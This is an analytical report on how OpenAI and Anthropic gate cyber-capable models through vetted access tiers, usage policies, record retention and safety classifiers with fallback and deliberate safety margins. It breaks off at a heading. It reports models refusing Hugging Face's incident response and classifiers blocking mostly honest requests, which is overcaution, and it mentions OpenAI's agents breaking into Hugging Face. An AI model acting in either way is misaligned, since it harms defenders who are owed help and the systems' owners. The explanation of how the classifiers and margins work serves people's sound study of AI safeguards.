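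On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) defends open application on principle and rejects the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Access would instead depend on "clear, objective criteria", identity checks that OpenAI would increasingly automate, and what OpenAI calls trust signals, meaning evidence about the user and the use.

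The programme has always had at least two tiers. Since August, OpenAI has run it under the name Daybreak, with an ordinary tier called Blue and a stricter one called Red.

| 2026 | After the ordinary application | After an invitation or further approval |
|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex with fewer blocks | More permissive models |
| April | Existing models with fewer blocks | GPT-5.4-Cyber |
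| May | GPT-5.5 with fewer blocks | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer blocks (Blue) | GPT-5.6-Cyber (Red) |
| September | Astra with the same safeguards as the public | Astra's most advanced security functions, for a small test group |
| Late in the year | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with fewer refusals; Astra with the same safeguards as the public (Blue) | Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals; GPT-6 Cyber after yet another approval (Red) |

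The special models at the stricter level all refuse less than the ordinary ones, and some have extra skills. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber for additional security work, such as analysing compiled software without its source code. OpenAI explained in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it had trained the successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. GPT-5.6-Cyber again had extra training, in finding zero-days and developing exploits.

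OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test that shows how much the Red tier matters. The company gave its models requests for advanced work of the most dangerous kind, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for an ordinary user and only slightly more, 2.0%, for a user with access to the open tier, Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. Blue members do get help with everyday defence, such as analysing malware or checking a patch.

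OpenAI's strongest models have also reached fewer people than its principle suggests. At the US government's request, it first limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved organisations. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI did not name them and said it did not want government-controlled access to become the norm. OpenAI didn't name Astra's first testers either. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they included the US government and companies already in the trusted-access programme. OpenAI was still working on the planned extension to Daybreak Blue when it last updated its guide to the programme, after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. At that point, Blue members could use Astra only with its standard safeguards.

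An individual who applies today needs a paid plan, a hardened login and a physical security key before the identity check begins. Organisations fill in an intake form and then go through "Know Your Business" verification, a check on the company itself that appears in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Passing these checks isn't enough, because OpenAI also considers risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor is hard to call objective, since applicants can hardly tell whether they meet it. Individuals cannot apply for Red, though OpenAI says some have it as an exception.

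### Anthropic opens applications

On 6 October Anthropic moved much closer to OpenAI's system. It already had a Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security professionals access to its generally available models with relaxed safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models. In April about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model. Now a freelance researcher with an ordinary paid subscription can apply to use one, though with more safeguards than a professional testing team has.

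The lowest tier, Defense Access, is the only one open to individuals. They need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with permission, and each may enrol up to 75 people. Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with a limit of 25 people. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier with the US government and sets no target time for the review.

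Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives more specific criteria than OpenAI does. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can qualify with, for example, a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. An organisation's own testing team must show proof of a security programme, confirm that someone with authority over each system approves tests in advance, and provide evidence of its skill. Anthropic makes the decision and warns that meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval.

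Glasswing's existing members move into Specialized Access, the top tier. A new applicant for that tier must show that it has authority to test critical systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic tells operators of critical infrastructure that most of them don't need the top tier. Some companies that Anthropic invited because their code is important will therefore have access that a similar company applying today might not get.

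### Refusals, mistakes and withdrawal

In August OpenAI told applicants that its verification "does not support retries or appeals". Support staff could not change a result or give further details about the reason for it. By November some applicants could try again, but OpenAI still said that its support staff could not override a decision or describe the checks behind it.

There is a reasonable case for this secrecy, because an impostor who learns which check she failed knows what to fake next time. But it also stops an honest applicant from correcting a mistake. One user wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that they had passed the check by the identity-verification service Persona but kept getting a message that verification had failed or the account was ineligible. Support staff replied that they had no way to escalate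 the case or find out what was wrong. The user said Anthropic's programme had approved them at once.

Another user lost access after more than a month as a member, according to the forum post *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*. Support confirmed that a technical problem was the cause and told the user to reapply, but the new application failed. Two posts can't establish how often this happens, but OpenAI has apologised for mishandling verification and removing access from a number of individual accounts. It invited those people to reapply under its current rules but did not promise to restore their access. When the company made the error, it would be fairer to restore the member's access, or at least have a person review the case.

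Anthropic lets a refused applicant reapply after seven days, with stronger evidence if there is any, and keep any lower tier of access that Anthropic has approved. This is better than allowing only one attempt, although Anthropic also judges the new application. Under Project Glasswing there was usually nothing to contest, because organisations that Anthropic didn't invite received neither a refusal nor reasons.

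Either company can also take access away. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw it "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An individual in OpenAI's programme can lose approval by switching off the required login protection or changing to a plan that doesn't qualify, and must go through review again to regain access, even after fixing the problem. Losing access is a serious risk for a company that has built its security work around one model, and neither provider's published terms give it an independent body to appeal to.

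### The case for a short list, and for an open door

Giving a model to a short list of organizations can protect many more people than those on the list. If the Linux Foundation finds a flaw in the kernel and its developers fix it, every server that installs the update benefits, including those whose owners are not part of Glasswing. This reasoning underlies Anthropic's figure of 100 million people per member and makes the choice of large software suppliers look sensible. A lab with 50 customers can also check each one's security and has fewer accounts to watch than a lab with thousands.

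The argument is weaker for software that is not widely shared. A hospital has old machines, an unusual configuration, and perhaps a booking system that a contractor wrote ten years ago. No supplier on the list will look for flaws in these systems. Anthropic accepted in June that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need access to the most advanced capabilities. The roughly 200 members on its list were at most about a thousandth of that number, though Anthropic meant the list to be temporary.

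OpenAI bases its case for open application on the expectation that many providers, including those that publish open weights, will soon offer models with strong offensive capability. It argues that if attackers will have such models anyway, the lab should get its own to as many defenders as possible before then. Open application also reaches independent researchers and small teams that a lab would not think to invite.

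An identity check confirms who someone is, but a criminal with a valid passport can pass it. Each additional member also gives thieves another account to take over. OpenAI requires hardware keys, monitors use, and limits access for customers whose requests it can't see. Its main protection, though, is to let members of the large open tier do much less with the model than members of the small one. According to the figures for GPT-5.6, an independent researcher whose work involves exploit chains can join the open tier and still have nearly all such requests refused.

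### Reported use of Mythos Preview by outsiders

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview may have failed on the day it announced the model. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat, including a third-party contractor, used the model that day. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond that environment or affected its own systems, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. The article also cited reports that the group had been using the model since its launch, which would mean about two weeks.

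If the reports are right, they weaken the argument that a short list prevents leaks, but they are poor evidence against having a list. Anthropic says these people got in through one of its own suppliers. A list half as long would not have stopped them, because none of the invited organisations had to do anything wrong. Restricting access to 50 organisations also leaves it open to far more than 50 people, because each organisation has employees and contractors, and the lab has suppliers.

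Some of Anthropic's later rules address part of this weakness. Since October, organisations with Red Team or Specialized Access have had to confirm that they run background checks and use company-controlled devices, and the cap limits how many people each may enrol. But these rules apply to Anthropic's customers, so they would not by themselves have prevented access through one of its suppliers.

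The incident is also a poor measure of harm, because a few curious people with a model for two weeks are much less dangerous than a criminal group with the same access. But Anthropic had withheld the model on the assumption that it could control who used it, and outsiders learned from the press that this control may have failed.

### Defenders who were left out

Volunteer maintainers are the hardest group to serve through an invitation list. They look after code that large companies depend on, often with no security team or budget. In April Anthropic gave $2.5 million to two open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, and in August it set up a $35 million fund of usage credits, partly for open-source developers, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported. By April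 OpenAI had given free security scans to more than 1,000 open-source projects. It also accepts requests for subsidised Daybreak access from maintainers and nonprofits, but OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* does not guarantee applicants funding or access to a model.

On 8 October Anthropic (2026) launched a free scanning service for open-source projects and conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It also said that the open-source community faced severe shortages of resources. Since June it had described the bottleneck as checking, disclosing and patching flaws once a model has found them, so this was not an admission that it had chosen the wrong members. If Anthropic is right about the bottleneck, a maintainer who was left out in April may have needed help with that work more than she needed Mythos Preview. A scan run by somebody else, with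 a proposed patch attached, could then be more useful to her than an account, though she would still have to wait for others to decide when to look at her code and what to look for.

Small security firms have a different complaint, which is that their competitors got access first. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security products, were among the first named participants in each lab's programme. Axios wrote that access to models had become a competitive advantage and that the labs were now helping to decide who had it. The labs also benefit, because selective access lets them sell a capability they consider too dangerous to release to the public.

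Under Anthropic's October rules, a testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof can qualify only if it has been in business for at least a year, employs at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and supplies evidence of recent work. A consultant working alone can't meet the two-tester requirement, and individuals can get only Defense Access. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs a further approval for each service it offers.

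A delay in granting access can exclude a defender as effectively as a refusal. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face respond. According to Forlini, Hugging Face said this forced it to turn to a Chinese open-source model. A two-day review is quick for most purposes but too slow for a company already under attack, so any firm that might need such help would have to apply in advance.

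Large American banks were well represented among the first participants. JPMorganChase was a launch partner in Glasswing, and OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 participants, eight of them big US financial companies, including Citi and Goldman Sachs. OpenAI did not present this list as complete, but it included no small or foreign banks. Neither OpenAI's list nor the published list of Glasswing's first participants included a bank supervisor. OpenAI did give GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British government institutes that test AI models.

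Bank supervisors need access to a withheld model, or at least to the results of testing with it. If the model can find serious flaws in banking software, a supervisor has to judge how exposed its banks are, and without access or results it must rely on what the banks tell it. Anthropic's Red Team tier now accepts government testing teams. A supervisor that relies on outside testers would have to hire a firm that has its own approval, since Anthropic wants the testing firm itself to apply.

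Foreign governments' access depends on the US government as well as on the labs. All eleven of Glasswing's launch partners were American. The June expansion extended access to NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Ten days later, the US government issued the export-control order, which required licences before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. American organisations regained access first.

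Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to the best models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies. They don't think this leaves allies defenceless today, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. The danger grows as models improve and defenders come to rely on them. Among other remedies, they propose that states negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. A guarantee from Anthropic alone would have done little to protect access in June, because the company was obeying an order. The guarantee would have to come from the US government, which also helps review anyone who asks for Anthropic's highest tier, including a European grid operator that wants to test its own network.

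## How usage policies change when permission depends on the user

Users admitted to one of these programmes must still follow the lab's usage policy. Anthropic tells verified security professionals that the policy "still applies in full", and OpenAI tells its trusted users that they must still follow its usage policies and terms of use. Admission means the model will do more of the work that the policy already allows.

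### What the public rules forbid

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November. Its section on breaking into computers dates from an update that took effect in September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of this autumn's changes as clarifications of existing rules.

Most of the bans in this section apply only when a system's owner has not consented. Without consent, a user may not look for or exploit vulnerabilities in a system, break into it, bypass its security controls, or build automated tools for compromising many systems at once. Regardless of consent, users may not create or distribute malware, which is software written to do harm, or carry out denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working.

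The section ends with an exception for legal security research, testing and tool development. Users may do this work on systems they own or operate, on other people's systems with the owner's authorisation, and within the rules of an authorised bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws) or disclosure policy. Read literally, the exception applies to every ban in the section, even those that don't mention consent, so a tester who writes imitation ransomware for a client's exercise does not break the section.

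The critical infrastructure section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has no such exception. It forbids unauthorised access to critical systems, such as those used in elections, healthcare and finance, and it forbids helping to disrupt or destroy power grids, water treatment and similar services. A tester with the grid operator's permission could presumably look for a way into the system, but could not cause a blackout to demonstrate a vulnerability.

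OpenAI's limits are similar. When it opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February, it said it wanted to prevent data exfiltration (copying data out of a system), the creation or deployment of malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. In May it said its safeguards would still block trusted users from actions such as stealing credentials and exploiting third parties' systems.

Anthropic's policy forbids users to act without the system owner's consent, but it doesn't require them to prove they have it. A court can apply that rule by looking at the contract afterwards, but a model has to answer at once. A hospital's security tester and an extortionist can type the same request and both claim to have permission. Anthropic therefore blocks by default a good deal of work that its policy allows, and it acknowledges in the policy that being blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation".

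Users haven't always received such a careful message. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Helton describes an error from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, saying that a request appeared to violate the usage policy. Helton registered for the Cyber Verification Program and a few days later had approval for "dual-use cybersecurity activities". Presumably Anthropic had not changed the policy in that time and had only learned more about who was asking.

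Anthropic looks for evidence of consent when an organisation applies. Under its published requirements, an in-house testing team must confirm that it gets approval in advance, but doesn't have to supply a copy each time. For any particular target, Anthropic therefore has the team's assurance, some evidence of its past work, and anything that monitoring detects.

### One request, different answers

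In May OpenAI published a comparison of how its models answer the same request at different levels of access. The first request was for a working demonstration of a flaw that was already public. An ordinary user of GPT-5.5 got either a notice that the system had flagged the chat or a refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a tool to check for vulnerable versions. A trusted user of the same model got the demonstration.

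The second request was to run the demonstration against a live system. This time GPT-5.5 refused the trusted user and offered to help check systems she owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model, built the attack and ran it against a local test service.

Neither request, as OpenAI printed it, mentions who owns the target or whether the owner agreed. OpenAI presents both as authorised work, but the only sign of authorisation is the account that sent them. Whether the model should help therefore depends on the user as well as the request, so someone who read only the transcript could not tell whether it had been right to help. OpenAI had defended this approach in April by arguing that risk "isn’t defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user and the level of access.

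Anthropic uses different product names for the two sets of permissions. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, launched together in June, are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic says its usage policy covers how people use its products and does not categorically exclude any industry. For its verification programme, Anthropic also considers who the users are. It explained in October that an organisation might be ineligible because its main business was not defence, and that the company also considered the organisation's legal environment and whom its work ultimately served.

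Permission also depends on purpose. Anthropic lifted its blocks only for the uses the applicant had described, and only for one organisation's account, according to its September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). Two approved companies could therefore have different permissions, depending on the uses each had described on its form.

The email also listed work that approved users still could not do, including ransomware development, mass data exfiltration and command-and-control infrastructure (the servers an intruder uses to direct compromised machines). This followed the scheme Anthropic was using in July, which separated prohibited uses from "dual use" work that it blocked by default but would allow vetted defenders to do.

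When Anthropic introduced its three tiers in October, it published a list of examples of what is forbidden in all of them. These are mostly effects and intentions, whereas the September examples were mostly tools and techniques. According to Anthropic, the new list includes mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The ban on stated malicious intent will catch only attackers who state it. The focus on effects and intentions suits professional testers better, because a realistic exercise may need the same tools that intruders use, and Red Team Access now covers the imitation of real adversaries. But the list is only a set of examples, so the absence of command-and-control servers from it does not prove that Anthropic now allows them.

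The case for such tiers is that a lab without them has to give the tester and the extortionist the same answer. Refusing both denies defenders a tool they have every right to use, while helping both aids the extortionist. The gap between OpenAI's two tiers in its GPT-5.6 test suggests how much this matters, because some requests of the kind that only the tier with stricter access reliably completes will come from people under contract to do that work.

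The objection is that a private company's opinion of a person now determines whether she can use the tool for lawful work. Two testers may have equally valid contracts with equally willing clients, yet only one passes the lab's checks. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) makes the related complaint that business customers depend on guardrails that Anthropic sets "without any real public governance structure".

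This seems a better objection to the vetting than to the tiers. Pharmacists and pilots also need permission to do things forbidden to other people, and few would prefer one rule for everybody. But a public body usually issues their licences under rules that anyone can read, and a refused applicant can usually challenge the decision.

### A ban that makes no exceptions for vetted users

On 8 December Anthropic added a rule of the older kind, which applies to everyone. *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* bars people from using Claude to develop new or improved methods of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems its security relies on. The new safeguards also apply to members of the Cyber Verification Program, both on Mythos 5.2 and on the models for general use.

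The rule followed a week of alarm over encryption. On 2 December the US National Security Agency had warned organisations to move quickly to newer encryption. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption* that the warning stemmed from flaws found by unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that both companies confirmed this three days later.

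Anthropic doesn't explain why vetted users get no exemption, but one plausible reason is that a broken algorithm is harder to fix than a software bug. A developer can patch a bug in one program, but a new way of breaking a standard algorithm would threaten every system that uses it, and replacing the algorithm could take years. One dishonest or careless user could therefore do much more harm, and a head start would help defenders less.

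The ban also hinders defence. People trust an encryption algorithm largely because capable mathematicians have tried to break it and failed, and the safeguards cover attacks on the newer algorithms that are meant to replace today's. A cryptographer checking whether a replacement is sound can't use Claude to look for a new attack on it. Anthropic still allows users to add encryption to an app and to find bugs in cryptographic code. It expects the change to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model, but warns that the safeguards may block some permitted work in number theory and in the design of new cryptography. The few people who work in those fields could therefore be affected much more than the percentage suggests.

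### What admitted users must do

Members of these programmes take on duties that ordinary customers don't have. The security company Mondoo says it was admitted only for defensive uses and must meet Anthropic's requirements on security, confidentiality and responsible use.

By default, Anthropic lets members work only on their own code, products and infrastructure, or look for flaws independently under a bug bounty or through coordinated disclosure. A firm with approval to serve clients must have its own staff operate the model. The client gets finished work, such as a report the staff have reviewed, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Otherwise the client would in effect be using the model without any vetting. Anthropic has since started accepting applications for some defensive products built on its models, but not for any that let customers give the model their own instructions.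 A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its membership.

Members in the upper two tiers may enrol only people on the team named in their application, not others in their organisation. If an organisation exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the programme's access until it is back within the limit. Customers who use the models through another company's product still deal with Anthropic on these matters. *Cyber Safeguards*, published by the maker of the programming tool Cursor, explains that any agreement is between the customer and Anthropic and that Cursor sets none of the terms.

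The programme's public page does not require participants to report flaws that the model finds. It allows coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and allows time for a fix. OpenAI has said it wants participants to "share what they discover", but this is not an obligation.

Project Glasswing partners could not at first share what they had found. Anthropic relaxed this rule in May. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that partners could now inform other security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, if they followed responsible disclosure norms. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic had begun sending partners the new terms the week before.

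The main justification for a short list of partners was that their discoveries would protect everyone else. A restriction that kept a partner bank from warning other banks weakened that justification. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* points out that small banks outside Glasswing depend on members such as JPMorganChase to tell them about flaws in software they share. It quotes Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, who said that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". There is still a good reason to limit what partners reveal, since a flaw is more dangerous when many people know about it before a patch exists.

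### Thirty days of stored requests

Since June Anthropic has required all prompts and answers on its Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days, even when the customer uses the model through another company's cloud. Mythos-class is Anthropic's term for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and models of similar or greater capability. Anthropic says the records help it detect attacks spread over many requests and new ways around its safeguards. It promises not to train models on the records, to log every time a person looks at them, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases.

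The change mattered most to businesses that had negotiated "zero data retention" agreements. Under these agreements, Anthropic stores a customer's inputs and outputs only when it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse, though it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. In June, Forrester told its clients that the new rule overrode these agreements for Mythos-class models, with no opt-out.

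By the autumn, Anthropic had begun to let organisations with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos use the verification programme for internal work without storage. It advises some others to ask their account team about an exemption. It also plans a service called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage that they control.

Once a lab lifts its blocks for a user, it has to rely mostly on monitoring to check whether she is keeping to the uses she described, and monitoring across many requests requires records. But a security team's prompts may contain a client's code and details of unpatched flaws, which makes the records worth stealing. A customer whom Anthropic trusts with the model therefore has to trust Anthropic to protect those records.

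Forrester also noticed that 30 days matched a period in a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government before release, and inferred that safety monitoring and government visibility were now "adjacent concepts". The match is weak evidence for this, because the order concerned models, not customers' prompts. Keeping records does, however, make it possible for a court to order a company to hand them over.

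An outsider can read some of these rules and not others:

| Rule | Where it is set out |
|---|---|
| Bans for all users, and the exception for authorised work | Anthropic's public usage policy |
| Bans that hold in every tier, limits on sharing access, conditions for client work | Anthropic's public programme page |
| The 30-day retention period | Anthropic's public announcement; exemptions are agreed with each customer |
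| The particular uses open to a member | In the September approval, the member's own application |
| Glasswing partners' duties, including what they may disclose | Terms sent to partners, which outsiders know mainly through the press |
| Limits for a government customer with special terms | That customer's contract |

Some of Glasswing's terms were still not public after the October changes. Anthropic told existing members that their access to their current models would continue on their existing terms.

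### A withheld model and the lab's own staff

Anthropic's usage policy applies to "anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic’s products or services". That definition doesn't depend on whether the public can buy the product, so the policy binds a Glasswing partner using Mythos as much as a student using Claude to improve an essay. On its face, it would also cover the Discord group that reportedly used Mythos Preview without permission. There is no reported agreement between the group and Anthropic about the model, though, and the obvious remedy was to cut off the group's access.

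For a model on general sale, the published policy covers most of what Anthropic and an ordinary customer have agreed about use. For a withheld model, there are also contracts, which may add duties or, for governments, relax restrictions. The published policy is therefore a fair guide to what a bank may do with Mythos, but a poor guide to what an intelligence agency may do.

It is less clear whether the policy binds Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's list of users includes individuals using its apps, developers and businesses, customers who come through cloud providers and resellers, and the end users of other companies' products. The list is not exhaustive, and an employee who uses Claude Code presumably submits inputs to a product, but a researcher who probes an unreleased model may not be using a product. Even if the policy covers her, the team that enforces it works for the same company,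 and its penalties, such as suspending access, are designed for customers.

Within days of the labs' unreleased models finding weaknesses in encryption, Anthropic forbade its users to develop new attacks of that kind with Claude. Anthropic says the safeguards apply to "all customers", which leaves unclear what its own researchers may do. They have good reasons to continue, because somebody has to find out how serious the weaknesses are. But Anthropic would then be keeping for itself a use that it denies even to the professionals it has vetted. Rules on development inside the lab, such as the controls OpenAI placed on internal work with Astra in August, apply more clearly to staff.

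### Government customers and the Pentagon dispute

The public usage policy, taken alone, does not allow a state to use Claude to attack another country's computers. An intelligence agency that breaks into a foreign network does not have the owner's authorisation, and the policy's section on computer intrusion makes no exception for operations that the agency's own government has approved.

But Anthropic also reserves the right in the policy to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the restrictions to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities". It may do this if it judges that the contract's restrictions and the safeguards are adequate. Some agencies have legal authority to break into foreign systems, so such a contract could permit attacks, but it could also forbid them. The National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview in April, and the public policy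 doesn't show whether the agency was allowed to use it only to protect American systems.

The verification programme doesn't establish whether a state may attack with a withheld model either. Government testing teams also need advance approval from someone with authority over the target, which rules out espionage. In October Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass on the capability or use it for something else. Any permission for a state to attack with a withheld model is probably in a separate contract.

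OpenAI showed GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal cyber defence staff in April. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) cites a source who said that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones. This is reassuring about who gets access, but it doesn't show that government and commercial customers have the same permissions once they have it.

The US government and Anthropic have already fought over who sets limits on how the company's models are used. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry in a log of changes to companies' terms, dates the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk to 27 February. Such a designation can restrict federal purchases from the company or subject them to closer scrutiny. The designation came after Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous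 weapons. The dispute predates the announcement of Mythos Preview by more than a month, and neither restriction concerned hacking. But a limit on offensive cyber operations would raise the same question of whether a supplier may refuse a use that the government considers lawful.

Each side has so far won one court ruling. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic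 asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they look, because they concern different laws and were decided on different points. According to these accounts, they address what the government may do to a supplier that insists on its limits, not whether Anthropic's limits were wise or what a state may do with a model that Anthropic has withheld from the public.

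The government can argue that the armed forces answer to elected officials and the law, and should not also have to answer to a software company. A commander would have reason to worry about a tool that its maker could change or switch off during an operation. Anthropic can reply that it is free to choose what it sells and on what terms, that the law may not yet address the surveillance AI makes possible, and that a government that dislikes its terms can buy from another company. The government's worry is a good reason not to rely on Claude for some purposes, but it less clearly justifies a designation that also affects contractors, who may want the model for ordinary work.

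The appeals court's reasoning could also apply well beyond Anthropic. The majority treated a developer's control over its model as a security risk. Structured access, in Shevlane's sense, works only while the developer keeps that control, and a lab that gave it up could no longer enforce its usage policy. A government that takes the risk seriously may want a copy of the model on its own machines, and the lab would then have to rely on the government's account of how it used the model.

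## Releasing the same model behind safety classifiers

Anthropic can negotiate a contract with a government, but it can't vet every member of the public, so it needs an automatic way to enforce its usage policy before it sells a model with strong offensive capability to everyone. In April it did not think it had a good enough one, so it withheld all of Mythos Preview. Nine weeks later, on 9 June 2026, it released one new model under two names, withholding only some of the model's functions from the public. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with filters on cybersecurity and a few other subjects. Claude Mythos 5 went to Project Glasswing's members with the cybersecurity filters lifted.

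Anthropic expected Glasswing's members to find Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so the case for selling Fable 5 depended heavily on its filters. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, who said the company was releasing the model now because it felt more confident in its guardrails. Nolan also notes that Anthropic had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing just over a week earlier. A company about to sell shares has a reason to want its best model on sale, so how the filters work and who tested them deserve close scrutiny.

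### What happens to a request

Suppose a tester hired by a hospital gives Fable 5 a program and asks for an exploit. A safety classifier, a smaller AI system, checks the request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the check covers everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user did not write can trigger the classifier. If the classifier flags nothing, Fable starts to answer, but a classifier can still stop the answer partway through.

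If the classifier flags the request, Fable does not answer. In Anthropic's own apps, the system normally passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is called fallback. The tester sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Opus then handles the rest of the conversation unless she switches back. If she does, her original request may trigger the classifier again. In either case, Anthropic normally keeps a record of the exchange for 30 days.

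Developers who build Fable into their own software have to set up fallback themselves. Until they do, their program gets only a signal that the model has stopped. An agent running unattended may then halt, because no one is there to rephrase the question.

The reasoning behind fallback is that Opus 4.8 was already on general sale, so its answers give an attacker little that was not available before. An honest user gets something more useful than a refusal, unless Opus's safeguards also block the request. Besides using the classifiers, Anthropic trains Fable to decline dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

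Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next-best model in June, but it has fallen well behind since Anthropic released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Biology requests that Fable can't answer now go to Opus 5, while cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 and 5.5 also have classifiers, which may send the riskier cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. An ordinary customer with such a request therefore gets an answer from a model two releases old, and the gap will widen with every new model unless Anthropic changes the fallback.

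### The safety margin

No classifier can perfectly separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, and many requests contain little information to judge them by. Anthropic therefore has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. With a lower threshold, the classifier misses fewer dangerous requests but blocks more harmless ones.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. The company calls these requests the safety margin, which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A cybersecurity request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

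The margin also gives some protection against bypasses. A user who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only requests in the margin, which were unlikely to do harm anyway. Anthropic considered the bypasses reported by the end of June to be minor ones of this kind. This is a reasonable way to design a filter, but nearly all the requests it blocks in the margin come from honest users.

After Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July, following the suspension, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers were supposed to block:

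| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in July |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
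| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

The rule on finding flaws looks hard to apply because it depends on whether another model could have found the same flaw, which nobody knows before the search begins. A classifier can only estimate this from the request and the code, and Anthropic would have to keep revising the rule as rival models improved.

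### Who tested the safeguards

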